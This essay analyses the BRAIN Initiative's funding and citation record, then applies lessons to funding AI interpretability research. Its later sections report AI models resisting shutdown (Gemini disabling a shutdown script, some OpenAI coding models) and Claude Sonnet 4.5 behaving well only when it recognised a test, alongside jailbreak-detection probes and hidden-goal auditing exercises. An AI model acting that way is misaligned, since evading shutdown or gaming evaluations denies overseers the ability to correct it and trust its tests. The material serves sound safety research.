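Cory Miller, a neuroscientist at the University of California, San Diego, estimated in The Transmitter's *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year* that the Initiative would lose roughly $1 billion by 2026. His estimate is about right relative to the 2023 peak, which gives a shortfall of $888 million for 2024 to 2026. But 2023 was an exceptional year, so the recommended average of $450 million a year is a better baseline for judging whether NIH received what its planners had asked for. The shortfall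 from that average is only $198 million. Neither shortfall is adjusted for inflation since 2014.

The Cures Act money ends after fiscal 2026. The House's 2027 spending bill contains none, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If the base stays at $234 million, the Initiative will have about a third of its 2023 budget. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations asked for $468 million in March 2026. That would restore the base to its 2022 level. The Senate committee released its own bill on 16 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

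### Whether the discovery phase had long enough

The planners had reserved fiscal 2021 to 2025 mainly for discovery. NIH received $2.58 billion in those five years, more than half the recommended ten-year total, so Congress did not underfund the phase as a whole. But 72 per cent of the money came in the first three years.

Research on circuits is slow. A five-year grant that began in 2021 runs until 2026, and some of its papers will appear after that. NIH also paid many awards in two parts, with three years' money at the start and the rest after an administrative review. A five-year grant paid this way from 2023 would need money from the 2026 and 2027 budgets for its last two years.

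The discovery phase therefore lasted about one round of five-year grants. That was long enough to see whether laboratories could use the new tools and publish the results, but too short for a second round in which they might have tested the explanations from the first. NIH stopped taking applications for one of the main programmes before that second round could begin.

### A billion dollars of circuit research

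The fullest public record of what the circuit grants produced is the analysis by Bader and colleagues, all of whom work for NIH. It covers about $1 billion of awards from 2014 to 2023, less than a third of NIH's spending on the Initiative in those years. These awards supported the part of the plan in which laboratories used tools such as probes, microscopes and cell atlases to study circuits. Every award had to combine behaviour, measurements of neural activity and quantitative methods. NIH had separated this research from technology development in fiscal 2015, so the analysis provides little evidence about whether the grants to develop those tools succeeded.

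Bader and colleagues report that NIH spent $384 million on small projects and $403 million on teams. Another $100 million went to studies that record from or stimulate the human brain through electrodes inside the skull, and $65 million to theories, models and methods. Elsewhere in the paper, the small projects add up to $348.6 million and the teams to $399.4 million. The $384 million may be $348 million with two digits swapped. If so, NIH favoured teams a little more than the first figures suggest.

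The paper also has some evidence on whether the Initiative took money from other neuroscience. NIH's spending on comparable research outside the Initiative grew fairly steadily, by an average of 4.2 per cent a year, over the ten years before the launch and the ten after. A large diversion of money should have slowed that growth. Small laboratories could still have lost money while the total grew, and Bader and colleagues did not compare this growth with that of fields that had no such programme.

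They conclude that the circuit programme brought a "more than fourfold increase in the rate of funding" for basic experimental neuroscience. This seems to refer to how fast funding grew, since the programme added 12.5 percentage points to the existing annual growth of 4.2%. An extra $100 million a year would have quadrupled spending only if NIH had previously been spending about $33 million a year.

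### The Relative Citation Ratio

Raw citation counts favour older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, and papers in large fields, where more people are available to cite them. Bader and colleagues therefore also used the Relative Citation Ratio (RCR), which compares a paper's citation rate with that of papers on similar topics from the same year:

RCR = citations per year ÷ citations per year expected for that topic and year

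Suppose a paper on zebrafish vision has 30 citations after three years, or 10 a year. If similar papers from the same year typically receive 5 a year, its relative citation ratio (RCR) is 2. An RCR of 1 means a paper is cited about as often as the median paper of its kind.

The method uses reference lists to decide which papers are similar. It defines the zebrafish paper's topic by the other papers cited in articles that cite it. The score therefore depends on which papers are cited alongside a given paper. If most articles that cite it also cite a few famous papers, the comparison will be harder than for an equally popular paper cited alongside obscure ones.

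### The missing comparison group

In comments published by the journal *eLife*, one reviewer of *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s Impacts in Systems and Computational Neuroscience, 2014-2023*, the first version of the analysis, pointed out that it compared BRAIN papers only with their fields in general. Grants won in tough competition are likely to lead to better-cited work than the field average, so high scores might reflect the selection of good applicants and not "anything special about the Brain Initiative". The reviewer guessed that selection was not the explanation but wanted the paper to show this. *eLife* rated the evidence for impact "incomplete".

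Bader and colleagues responded by adding a comparison group of R01 grants from outside the Initiative. An R01 is NIH's standard grant for a project that a researcher proposes. The group had 115 grants in the revised preprint and 127 grants, linked to 2,095 articles, in the final paper. *eLife* then called the paper's summary "convincing".

The remedy only partly addresses the reviewer's objection. It compares BRAIN grants with other successful grants, but the researchers who won them may still differ. Applicants who could assemble a team to record, model and perturb a circuit may already have had unusually strong laboratories. The paper's methods section describes how NIH staff assembled the broad pool of neuroscience grants, but not how they chose these 127. That pool also includes molecular, developmental and disease research, which the BRAIN circuit grants mostly do not cover.

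### Papers per award and per dollar

Dividing the published totals gives a simple check on the paper's claims.

| Award | Number | Papers | Papers per award | Median per award | Total cost | Papers per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small project, exploratory | 60 | 99 | 1.7 | 1 | $36.4 million | 2.7 |
| Small project, five years | 137 | 624 | 4.6 | 4 | $312.2 million | 2.0 |
| Team, exploratory | 40 | 366 | 9.2 | 9 | $118.7 million | 3.1 |
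| Team, five years | 22 | 618 | 28.1 | 25 | $280.7 million | 2.2 |
| Comparison R01 | 127 | 2,095 | 16.5 | 9 | Not given | 5 (median) |

A five-year team award produced about six times as many papers as a five-year small project. The team award cost about $12.8 million on average and the small project $2.3 million, so the cost per paper was nearly the same whether the money went to teams or single laboratories.

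Bader and colleagues say that the five-year BRAIN awards, except the team awards, had publication rates similar to those of the comparison grants. But the comparison grants produced 3.6 times as many papers per award as the small projects, or 2.25 times as many by median.

The age of the grants accounts for some of this. Bader and colleagues froze their data in 2023, and they explain in the first version of their paper that the totals include awards still in their first year. The comparison grants date from 2014 onwards, while NIH's first call for five-year small projects has a document number from 2017. If NIH had made equal numbers of awards each year, the average comparison grant would have been about five years old at the end of 2023, and the average small project about three and a half.

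If we also assume that a typical grant produces no papers for two years and then produces them at a steady rate, the comparison group would have about 1.8 times as many papers per award because of age alone. Multiplying the small projects' figures by 1.8 raises their median from 4 to about 7, fairly close to the comparison group's 9. It raises their mean from 4.6 to about 8, still half the comparison group's 16.5. The claim is therefore defensible for the typical award only with this adjustment, which the paper does not make, and it is not defensible for the group as a whole.

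The comparison figure may also be too high. NIH does not usually separate papers from a grant's first term and papers from its renewals. The count for a long-running R01 renewed in 2016 might therefore include papers from years earlier, whereas no BRAIN grant existed before 2014. A few such grants could explain why the comparison group's mean is so far above its median. NIH could settle the question by counting the papers from each grant's first five years, using only grants at least five years old.

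The difference in cost per paper is harder to attribute to the age of the awards. The median comparison grant produced 5 papers per $1 million, while the median five-year BRAIN award produced 2 if it was for a small project or a team, and only 1 if it was for human research. Some of the money from recent BRAIN awards had gone to work that was not yet published, but the same was true of recent R01s. Experiments that combine recording, behaviour and modelling probably also cost more per paper. The extra cost would be worthwhile if the papers explained more, but paper counts don't measure that.

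### Better-cited papers and a doubtful figure

The citation measures are kinder to the Initiative.

| Award | Median RCR per paper | Median citations per award | Median citations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human research, exploratory | 2.5 | 212 | 62 |
| Human research, five years | 1.9 | 73 | 21 |
| Small project, exploratory | 1.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Small project, five years | 1.7 | 48 | 14 |
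| Team, exploratory | 1.5 | 132 | 38 |
| Team, five years | 2.6 | 669 | 195 |
| Theories, models and methods | 1.2 | 79 | 23 |
| Comparison R01 | 1.1 | 191 | 117 |

Every kind of BRAIN award had a higher median RCR than the comparison grants. This is the Initiative's best result in the analysis because the RCR, unlike the raw totals, adjusts for the age of each paper. The typical small project had fewer papers and far fewer citations than the typical R01, but its papers were cited more relative to others on the same topics. The advantage was slight for awards in theories, models and methods.

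Bader and colleagues also list the five-year team awards among the most cost-efficient, but this depends on a figure of 195 citations per $1 million, which is difficult to reconcile with their other numbers. The median team award had 669 citations and the average one cost about $12.8 million, which gives about 52 citations per $1 million. Their reported rate of about 2 papers per $1 million does match their other numbers, 25 papers for $12.8 million.

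A median of many ratios can differ from a ratio of two typical values, so the calculation does not prove that 195 is wrong. But an award with 669 citations would have to cost only $3.4 million to reach 195 citations per million dollars, and the median team spent $2.9 million in a single year. If 52 is closer to the truth, the ordinary R01s, at 117, received more than twice as many citations per dollar as the teams. The figure of 195 appeared in the first version, and the reviewers did not question it in their published reviews.

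One reviewer questioned whether the RCR was useful at all for judging the team awards. Bader and colleagues disagreed because the RCR adjusts for year and topic. This does make it fairer than a raw count, but it still counts all citations equally, whether the citing author built on a finding, used software or thought the result was mistaken.

Other researchers may cite the NIH-supported International Brain Laboratory's map of the mouse brain heavily just because the data are public and useful. The map would deserve a high RCR for that, but the score would be a poor guide to whether anyone understood the circuit. NIH could better assess whether the research explains circuits by giving specialists a random sample of papers from BRAIN and comparison grants, with the funders' names removed. They could count how many papers propose a mechanism and how many confirm one of its predictions by perturbing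 the circuit.

### Theories, models and methods

The $65 million for theories, models and methods was about 7 per cent of the circuit programme's spending. That share understates NIH's support for theory, because the other circuit awards also had to include quantitative work, and NIH already ran a separate computational neuroscience programme with the National Science Foundation. But Bader and colleagues describe the BRAIN scheme as a "tool building" programme, which matches its rules better than its name.

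Each award lasted three years. Applicants had to have end users evaluate whatever they built. For example, another laboratory might try an analysis program on its own recordings. Applicants could run experiments only to estimate a model's parameters or to test whether the product worked. After the first round, NIH also required results that applied to individual cells and to intervals shorter than a second. This requirement kept the work close to what the new instruments measured, but it ruled out theories that explain behaviour without reference to single cells.

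The requirement for end-user evaluation addresses a weakness of software grants, which can lead to a publication about a program even if no one outside the laboratory can run it. Bader and colleagues do not report what the end users concluded. They measure popularity by stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The popular products included several programs for processing calcium-imaging films and one that breaks such films into simpler components. The measure is biased towards software, because an abstract theory would attract few stars even if it were correct.

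The awards also produced a median of 7 papers per $1 million, the highest of any group. This is not surprising, because theory and software need no microscopes or animals. The high output per dollar suggests that NIH could have funded considerably more of this work without cutting much from the experiments. Doubling the scheme would have cost another $65 million, about the price of five average team awards.

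### Staged awards

NIH gave many groups a small exploratory award for two or three years, and they could then compete for a larger five-year award. It made 17 exploratory team awards in 2014 and 2015. Ten of them, or 59 per cent, led to a five-year team award, and 76 per cent led to some further NIH grant for similar work. Bader and colleagues call this a "highly successful mechanism of continuity" and contrast it with the 21.3 per cent success rate for NIH research project grants in 2023.

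That contrast is misleading because the 21.3 per cent is a rate per application, while the 59 per cent is a rate per team, however many times the team applied. If each application had an independent 21.3 per cent chance, a team that applied four times would win at least once with probability

1 − 0.787⁴ ≈ 0.62

or 62 per cent. The BRAIN teams may well have needed fewer attempts, but the paper does not say how many they made.

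Other NIH programmes are a better comparison. Of the large neuroscience centres funded by the National Institute of Mental Health, 73 per cent won renewal, as did 71 per cent of multi-part projects in basic neuroscience. The teams' 76 per cent is about the same, especially since one more or one fewer renewal would change it by six points. The first version of the analysis gave 85 per cent for multi-part projects, which suggests that these rates are sensitive to how NIH staff count renewals. The staff used software to find later grants with similar content, then read titles and abstracts to decide whether each continued the original work.

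The small exploratory projects advanced much less often. Only 13 per cent led to a five-year BRAIN project and 30 per cent to any later NIH grant, compared with 47 per cent for NIH's usual pilot grants in neuroscience. Bader and colleagues describe the 13 per cent as a sign of a "high-risk/high-reward" scheme and the teams' 59 per cent as "healthy". Both descriptions could be fair, but no result would count as failure if low rates are taken to show boldness and high rates quality. NIH could avoid this by stating, before the awards begin, what share of projects it expects to advance.

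A team could also win a five-year award without first holding an exploratory one, as 11 of the 20 teams that Bader and colleagues traced did. NIH could therefore test staging more fairly than the advancement rate does, by comparing what teams with and without exploratory awards had achieved by the end of their five years. If the teams with exploratory awards did no better, the early stage may have helped NIH choose among applicants, but it probably did little to improve their research.

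## What the record suggests for funding interpretability tools

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. A language model is a neural network that turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that control the arithmetic are called weights, and the intermediate results for a particular piece of text are called activations. Activations are the model's closest equivalent to a recording of neurons. Engineers design the training that sets the weights, but they don't specify what the model learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

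Funders of interpretability research face a choice like the one NIH faced in 2014. They can pay for general instruments and expect explanations to follow, or they can start with something they want explained.

### The main tools

A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things, so studying units one at a time can be confusing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of patterns from a long dictionary:

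*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a pattern of activations, each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many patterns at once, so most of the *f*s are zero. Researchers call each pattern a latent and hope it will correspond to a concept people recognise, such as a question mark or a French city.

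Activation patching is a form of perturbation. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and then on "The Colosseum is in the city of". During the second run, they replace the activations at one place in the network with those from the first run. If the model now outputs "Paris", that place carries information about the landmark.

An attribution graph shows which internal features contributed to which others, and to the answer, for one prompt. If the prompt asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a feature for Dallas contributing to one for Texas, which then contributes to the answer "Austin". Researchers usually make these graphs by replacing parts of the model with an approximation that is easier to read. They then need to patch the original model to check that it works the same way as the approximation.

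Two simpler tools are alternatives to these. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples so that the sum detects something, such as a harmful request. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from the activations to change the model's behaviour.

Large models also need expensive computers. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they need 810 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a typical AI processor has. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs models like this for researchers who don't have the hardware. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* explains that users can inspect and modify a model's calculations remotely. Access is free, and the computers include a National Science Foundation (NSF) cluster at the University of Illinois, according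 to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

### Who pays for them

AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, fund much of the best-known interpretability work through their own teams. Investors have also funded specialist companies. Goodfire, which works only on interpretability, announced in February 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

Public funding has concentrated more on access to models. In a grant announced in 2024, NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to establish NDIF. NSF's larger partnership with the chip company NVIDIA provides $152 million for open AI models, as Wells describes in *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models*. The partnership gives researchers more models to inspect but does not specifically fund better ways to inspect them. Goodfire's single funding round was nearly 17 times the NDIF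 grant, although a company also has to fund products.

Interpretability is a small enough field for one laboratory's change of approach to matter. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Wiblin puts the number of researchers in the hundreds, up from a handful five years earlier. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on the task-driven approach that Nanda's team now favours.

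### Better methods or particular tasks

Early in 2025, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and more than a dozen other organisations published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A catalogue of open problems can be used to argue that researchers should improve their general methods first. But two of the co-authors, Nanda and Arthur Conmy, were also on a DeepMind team that reported disappointing results from SAEs that year.

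That team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, wanted to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks, wording designed to get round a model's refusals. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental features of its training prompts.

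The team scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector with one latent could not fit the training prompts. A detector with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

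The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see whether the SAE had discarded useful information. The table shows how much worse these probes did than a probe trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Similar new prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

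If these losses are in AUROC, as seems likely, a probe on the better SAE's reconstructions misranks about 4 pairs in 100, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. The losses are tiny until the prompts change, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the problem.

The SAE did reveal a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have told the two kinds of prompt apart by question marks alone. The team corrected this before comparing the methods, and the correction also helped the linear probe.

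Smith and colleagues tested one concept in one model, and they mention that researchers at Anthropic found SAEs slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse. But the wider evidence is mostly negative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler ones on many data sets. According to Smith and colleagues, the SAE probes rarely did better, mainly when many labels were wrong and perhaps when data were scarce. Two of the paper's five authors were also on the DeepMind team, so it was not a fully independent check.

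In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* said the team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team had spent much of 2024 trying to reduce the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low it had to be for them to be useful. It now starts with a problem and a proxy task, a measurable test on current models that stands in for the real goal. It tries the simplest methods first and favours new ones only after the standard ones have failed.

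One of its main examples is Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved badly in 0 per cent of Anthropic's existing alignment tests. The model had become good at recognising when someone was testing it. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind notes that such a vector could in principle cause bad behaviour by itself, but doubts that it did so here.

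In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defended the original goal, arguing that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when models change. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity. Gao also pointed to measurable progress. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. At 64 channels per head, that is more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team later explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team had trained new models to have few connections, so the result does not show that existing models have explanations this simple. Gao also conceded that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures.

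Another objection, made in a comment on the DeepMind announcement, is that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, similarly calls the task-driven approach "quietly broken". Google DeepMind accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One of Lindsey's reasons, that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, is also an argument for building tools early. In 2025, Google DeepMind read its Gemini model's written reasoning and then tested clearer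 instructions to work out why the model sometimes disabled a shutdown script. That method needs few resources, but it depends on the model writing down what matters. A tool that offers no advantage over it today may be necessary for a later model, and a funder who supports only the tools that work best now might have nothing ready.

### Where the comparison with neuroscience is weak

Interpretability has already borrowed ideas from neuroscience. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs to 1990s research on sparse coding, which began partly as a theory of how the visual cortex represents images with few active neurons. A later paper in that tradition was by Terrence Sejnowski, who went on to join NIH's working group. This history is a precedent for the method but not for a way of funding it. Applying the BRAIN Initiative's record to AI is an inference, and the two fields differ in an important way.

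Neuroscientists needed years of engineering to record a million neurons at about two samples a second. An AI researcher with a copy of a model can read every weight and activation exactly, change any of them, rerun the same prompt, and then restore the original. In Harvard University's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, describes a model as "a glass box" whose contents are visible but not yet understood. Access therefore seldom limits AI researchers, except those who cannot afford to run a large model or who study a company's private model. BRAIN's difficulty in turning data into explanations is more relevant to interpretability than its success with probes and microscopes. That success is weak evidence that more interpretability tools would help, because those instruments mostly solved a problem of access that AI researchers don't have.

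AI models also change much faster than brains do. A mouse atlas from 2023 still applies to mice today, but a detailed map of a 2023 language model may be of little use for understanding its successors. This is a reason to favor methods that researchers can reuse over expensive maps of particular models.

### Pair each tool with a question

The best support for this rule comes from the fly-vision models, which needed the circuit's task as well as its wiring to predict the direction of motion. Similarly, Google DeepMind learned little from six months of improving SAEs in general, and much more when it asked whether they could detect something specific.

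But Shiu and colleagues explained how flies feed by using a map that others had made for general use. Some discoveries in interpretability also came before their uses. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with helping engineers design better models of another kind. (An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next.) Researchers studying false statements by language models also found, by chance, SAE latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person or place. By adjusting these latents, they could make a model invent an answer or say it didn't know.

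The evidence supports asking applicants what question their tool would answer, but not denying all funding to exploratory work. An applicant who wants to build a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE) could name in advance one task, such as finding a hidden goal in a model, and the simplest existing method that the SAE would have to beat. The funder should keep a second task secret, because a tool could pass one test and still fail at related tasks. Google DeepMind warns, for example, that a lie detector could pass a test by spotting explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception.

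### Check it on known systems

The microprocessor study and Lappalainen and colleagues' tests on artificial networks both show how much can be learned about a method by testing it where the answer is already known. Neither was done to meet a funding rule, so the BRAIN record cannot show what would have happened if NIH had required such tests.

A check of this kind would have been useful before people invested so heavily in SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data from features they had chosen, then tested whether SAEs could find them. The SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the features, and a researcher who had not built the data might not realise that the rest existed.

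The failure on artificial data is a bad sign, because those data contained the kind of thing an SAE looks for and so were arguably the easier case. A method that fails on artificial data could still produce useful descriptions of a real model if real models don't contain a definite list of features. Smith and colleagues say it is unclear whether such "true concepts" exist.

AI researchers can also plant a known answer in a realistic model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Google DeepMind describes an exercise in which a team trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to find it. This is a good test for a new tool, but the investigators had access to data that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever search of the text could solve part of the problem. A funder could require one test with those documents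 available and one without.

Testing a tool on a known system usually takes little effort compared with building it, and a failed test can save years of work. Of the five rules, this one is the easiest to justify for AI, even though the evidence comes from individual experiments and not from NIH's grants.

### Require outside users

Neuropixels spread beyond its inventors with the help of outside testers and a manufacturer, but many other tools had not reached the people who needed them by 2019. NIH required end-user evaluation in one grant scheme, but without published results we can't tell whether it helped.

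SAEs had many users, but Google DeepMind still concluded that the field had invested too much in them. A tool can be popular because it works or because it is fashionable and easy to download, so counting users is not enough to judge its value. NDIF could therefore report how many teams outside Northeastern have used its service to reproduce a published result or answer a question of their own, as well as how many have opened an account.

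Interpretability tools are harder for outside researchers to use on companies' private models. Another research group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still resisted shutdown after receiving clear instructions, but Google DeepMind could not investigate because it had no access to the models' internals. Better software would not solve this problem, so a funder would have to negotiate access for independent researchers or accept that they will test the tools only on open models.

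Someone also has to keep a shared service running after its first grant ends. The NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025) lists uncertainty from "grant-cycle funding" as a threat to its data infrastructure, and says that incompatible standards force researchers to spend time preparing data instead of doing science. NDIF could have similar problems, so its funders should plan for maintenance and common formats from the start. Requiring outside users at the first stage would be too strict, though. The first light beads microscope needed custom parts, and such a rule might have prevented anyone from building it.

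### Fund theory and measures of behaviour early

NIH's advisers found in 2019 that theory lagged behind the instruments, and the programme for measuring behaviour came even later. Funding theory and behavioural measurement from the start might have helped, but nobody tried it, so we can't tell from this record whether earlier funding would have closed the gap.

The Sonnet 4.5 case is clearer evidence for measuring behaviour well. If researchers had searched the model's activations for the cause of its apparently perfect behaviour before recognising that the model behaved differently under test, they would have been explaining the wrong thing. A grant for a tool that detects deception should also pay someone to establish which examples really are deception. Google DeepMind found that Gemini had resisted shutdown because its instructions conflicted, and that it always complied once the prompt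 gave shutdown priority.

Research on SAEs shows that theory matters but does not guarantee success. Researchers had no theory of how much reconstruction error was acceptable, so they could not interpret their own progress. But they did have a theory that models represent concepts as sparse combinations of directions, which encouraged them to invest in SAEs before they had good evidence that SAEs were useful. Funders should therefore ask applicants for theory grants to make a prediction that could fail. Smith and colleagues made a good one about unfamiliar prompts and learned a lot when it turned out to be wrong.

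In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues think the field mainly lacks criteria for evaluation, not new methods. They would judge research by whether it helps people outside interpretability make decisions or change a system. This would favour work on behaviour over pure theory, since a theory may take years to affect decisions.

### Plan an independent comparison

BRAIN's reviewers mostly had ties to the programme or its field, and the director's office coordinated the 2025 roadmap, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative (2025). The comparison group in the main citation analysis was added late, which made the results hard to interpret. Choosing one before making the awards would have been much easier.

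People inside a field can be candid about it, as the DeepMind team was when it published strong evidence against a tool it had spent a year developing. But even careful researchers can mislead themselves without a comparison. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues recall that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

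Comparing grants would be difficult in such a small field. Suppose a funder supports 20 teams and follows 20 others that narrowly missed out, and 10 of the funded teams build a useful tool while only 6 of the others do. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. Some unsuccessful applicants would also find money from companies or investors, which would make the funder's effect harder to see. And the results might arrive after the models and methods had changed.

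It is more practical to compare investigators' results with and without a tool. An independent group could plant hidden goals in a set of models and randomly assign investigators to work with or without a new tool for the same number of hours. With 100 investigations on each side, if the tool made no difference, a gap as large as that between success rates of 50 and 30 per cent would occur in fewer than one experiment in 100. The experiment would show whether the tool helped, but not whether the original grant caused the tool to exist.

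### If AI systems build the tools

Automation could make experiments of this size affordable. Google DeepMind says some investigations are now systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants specifically to understand other models. An assistant might learn to predict the effect of changing a model's activations, or to find the neurons that switch a behaviour off. Its developers can score it automatically on millions of examples, so they can improve it by adding data and computing power.

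One such system has two parts. The first compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and the second answers questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. If the answers are accurate, the list must contain relevant information, and a person can read it. However, the second part might still use the concepts in ways that their labels don't suggest. A funder could test this by changing one concept on the list, asking a person to predict how the answer will change, and checking the prediction.

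By November 2026, Barez and colleagues were treating automated interpretability as one of six main approaches in the field and proposing guardrails for it. It is not yet clear how much automation will reduce the cost of building tools. If the reduction is large, grants that mainly pay programmers to write new tools will be harder to justify. Funders will then have many more tools and explanations to choose from, and more reason to fund models with known answers, access for outside researchers and independent tests.
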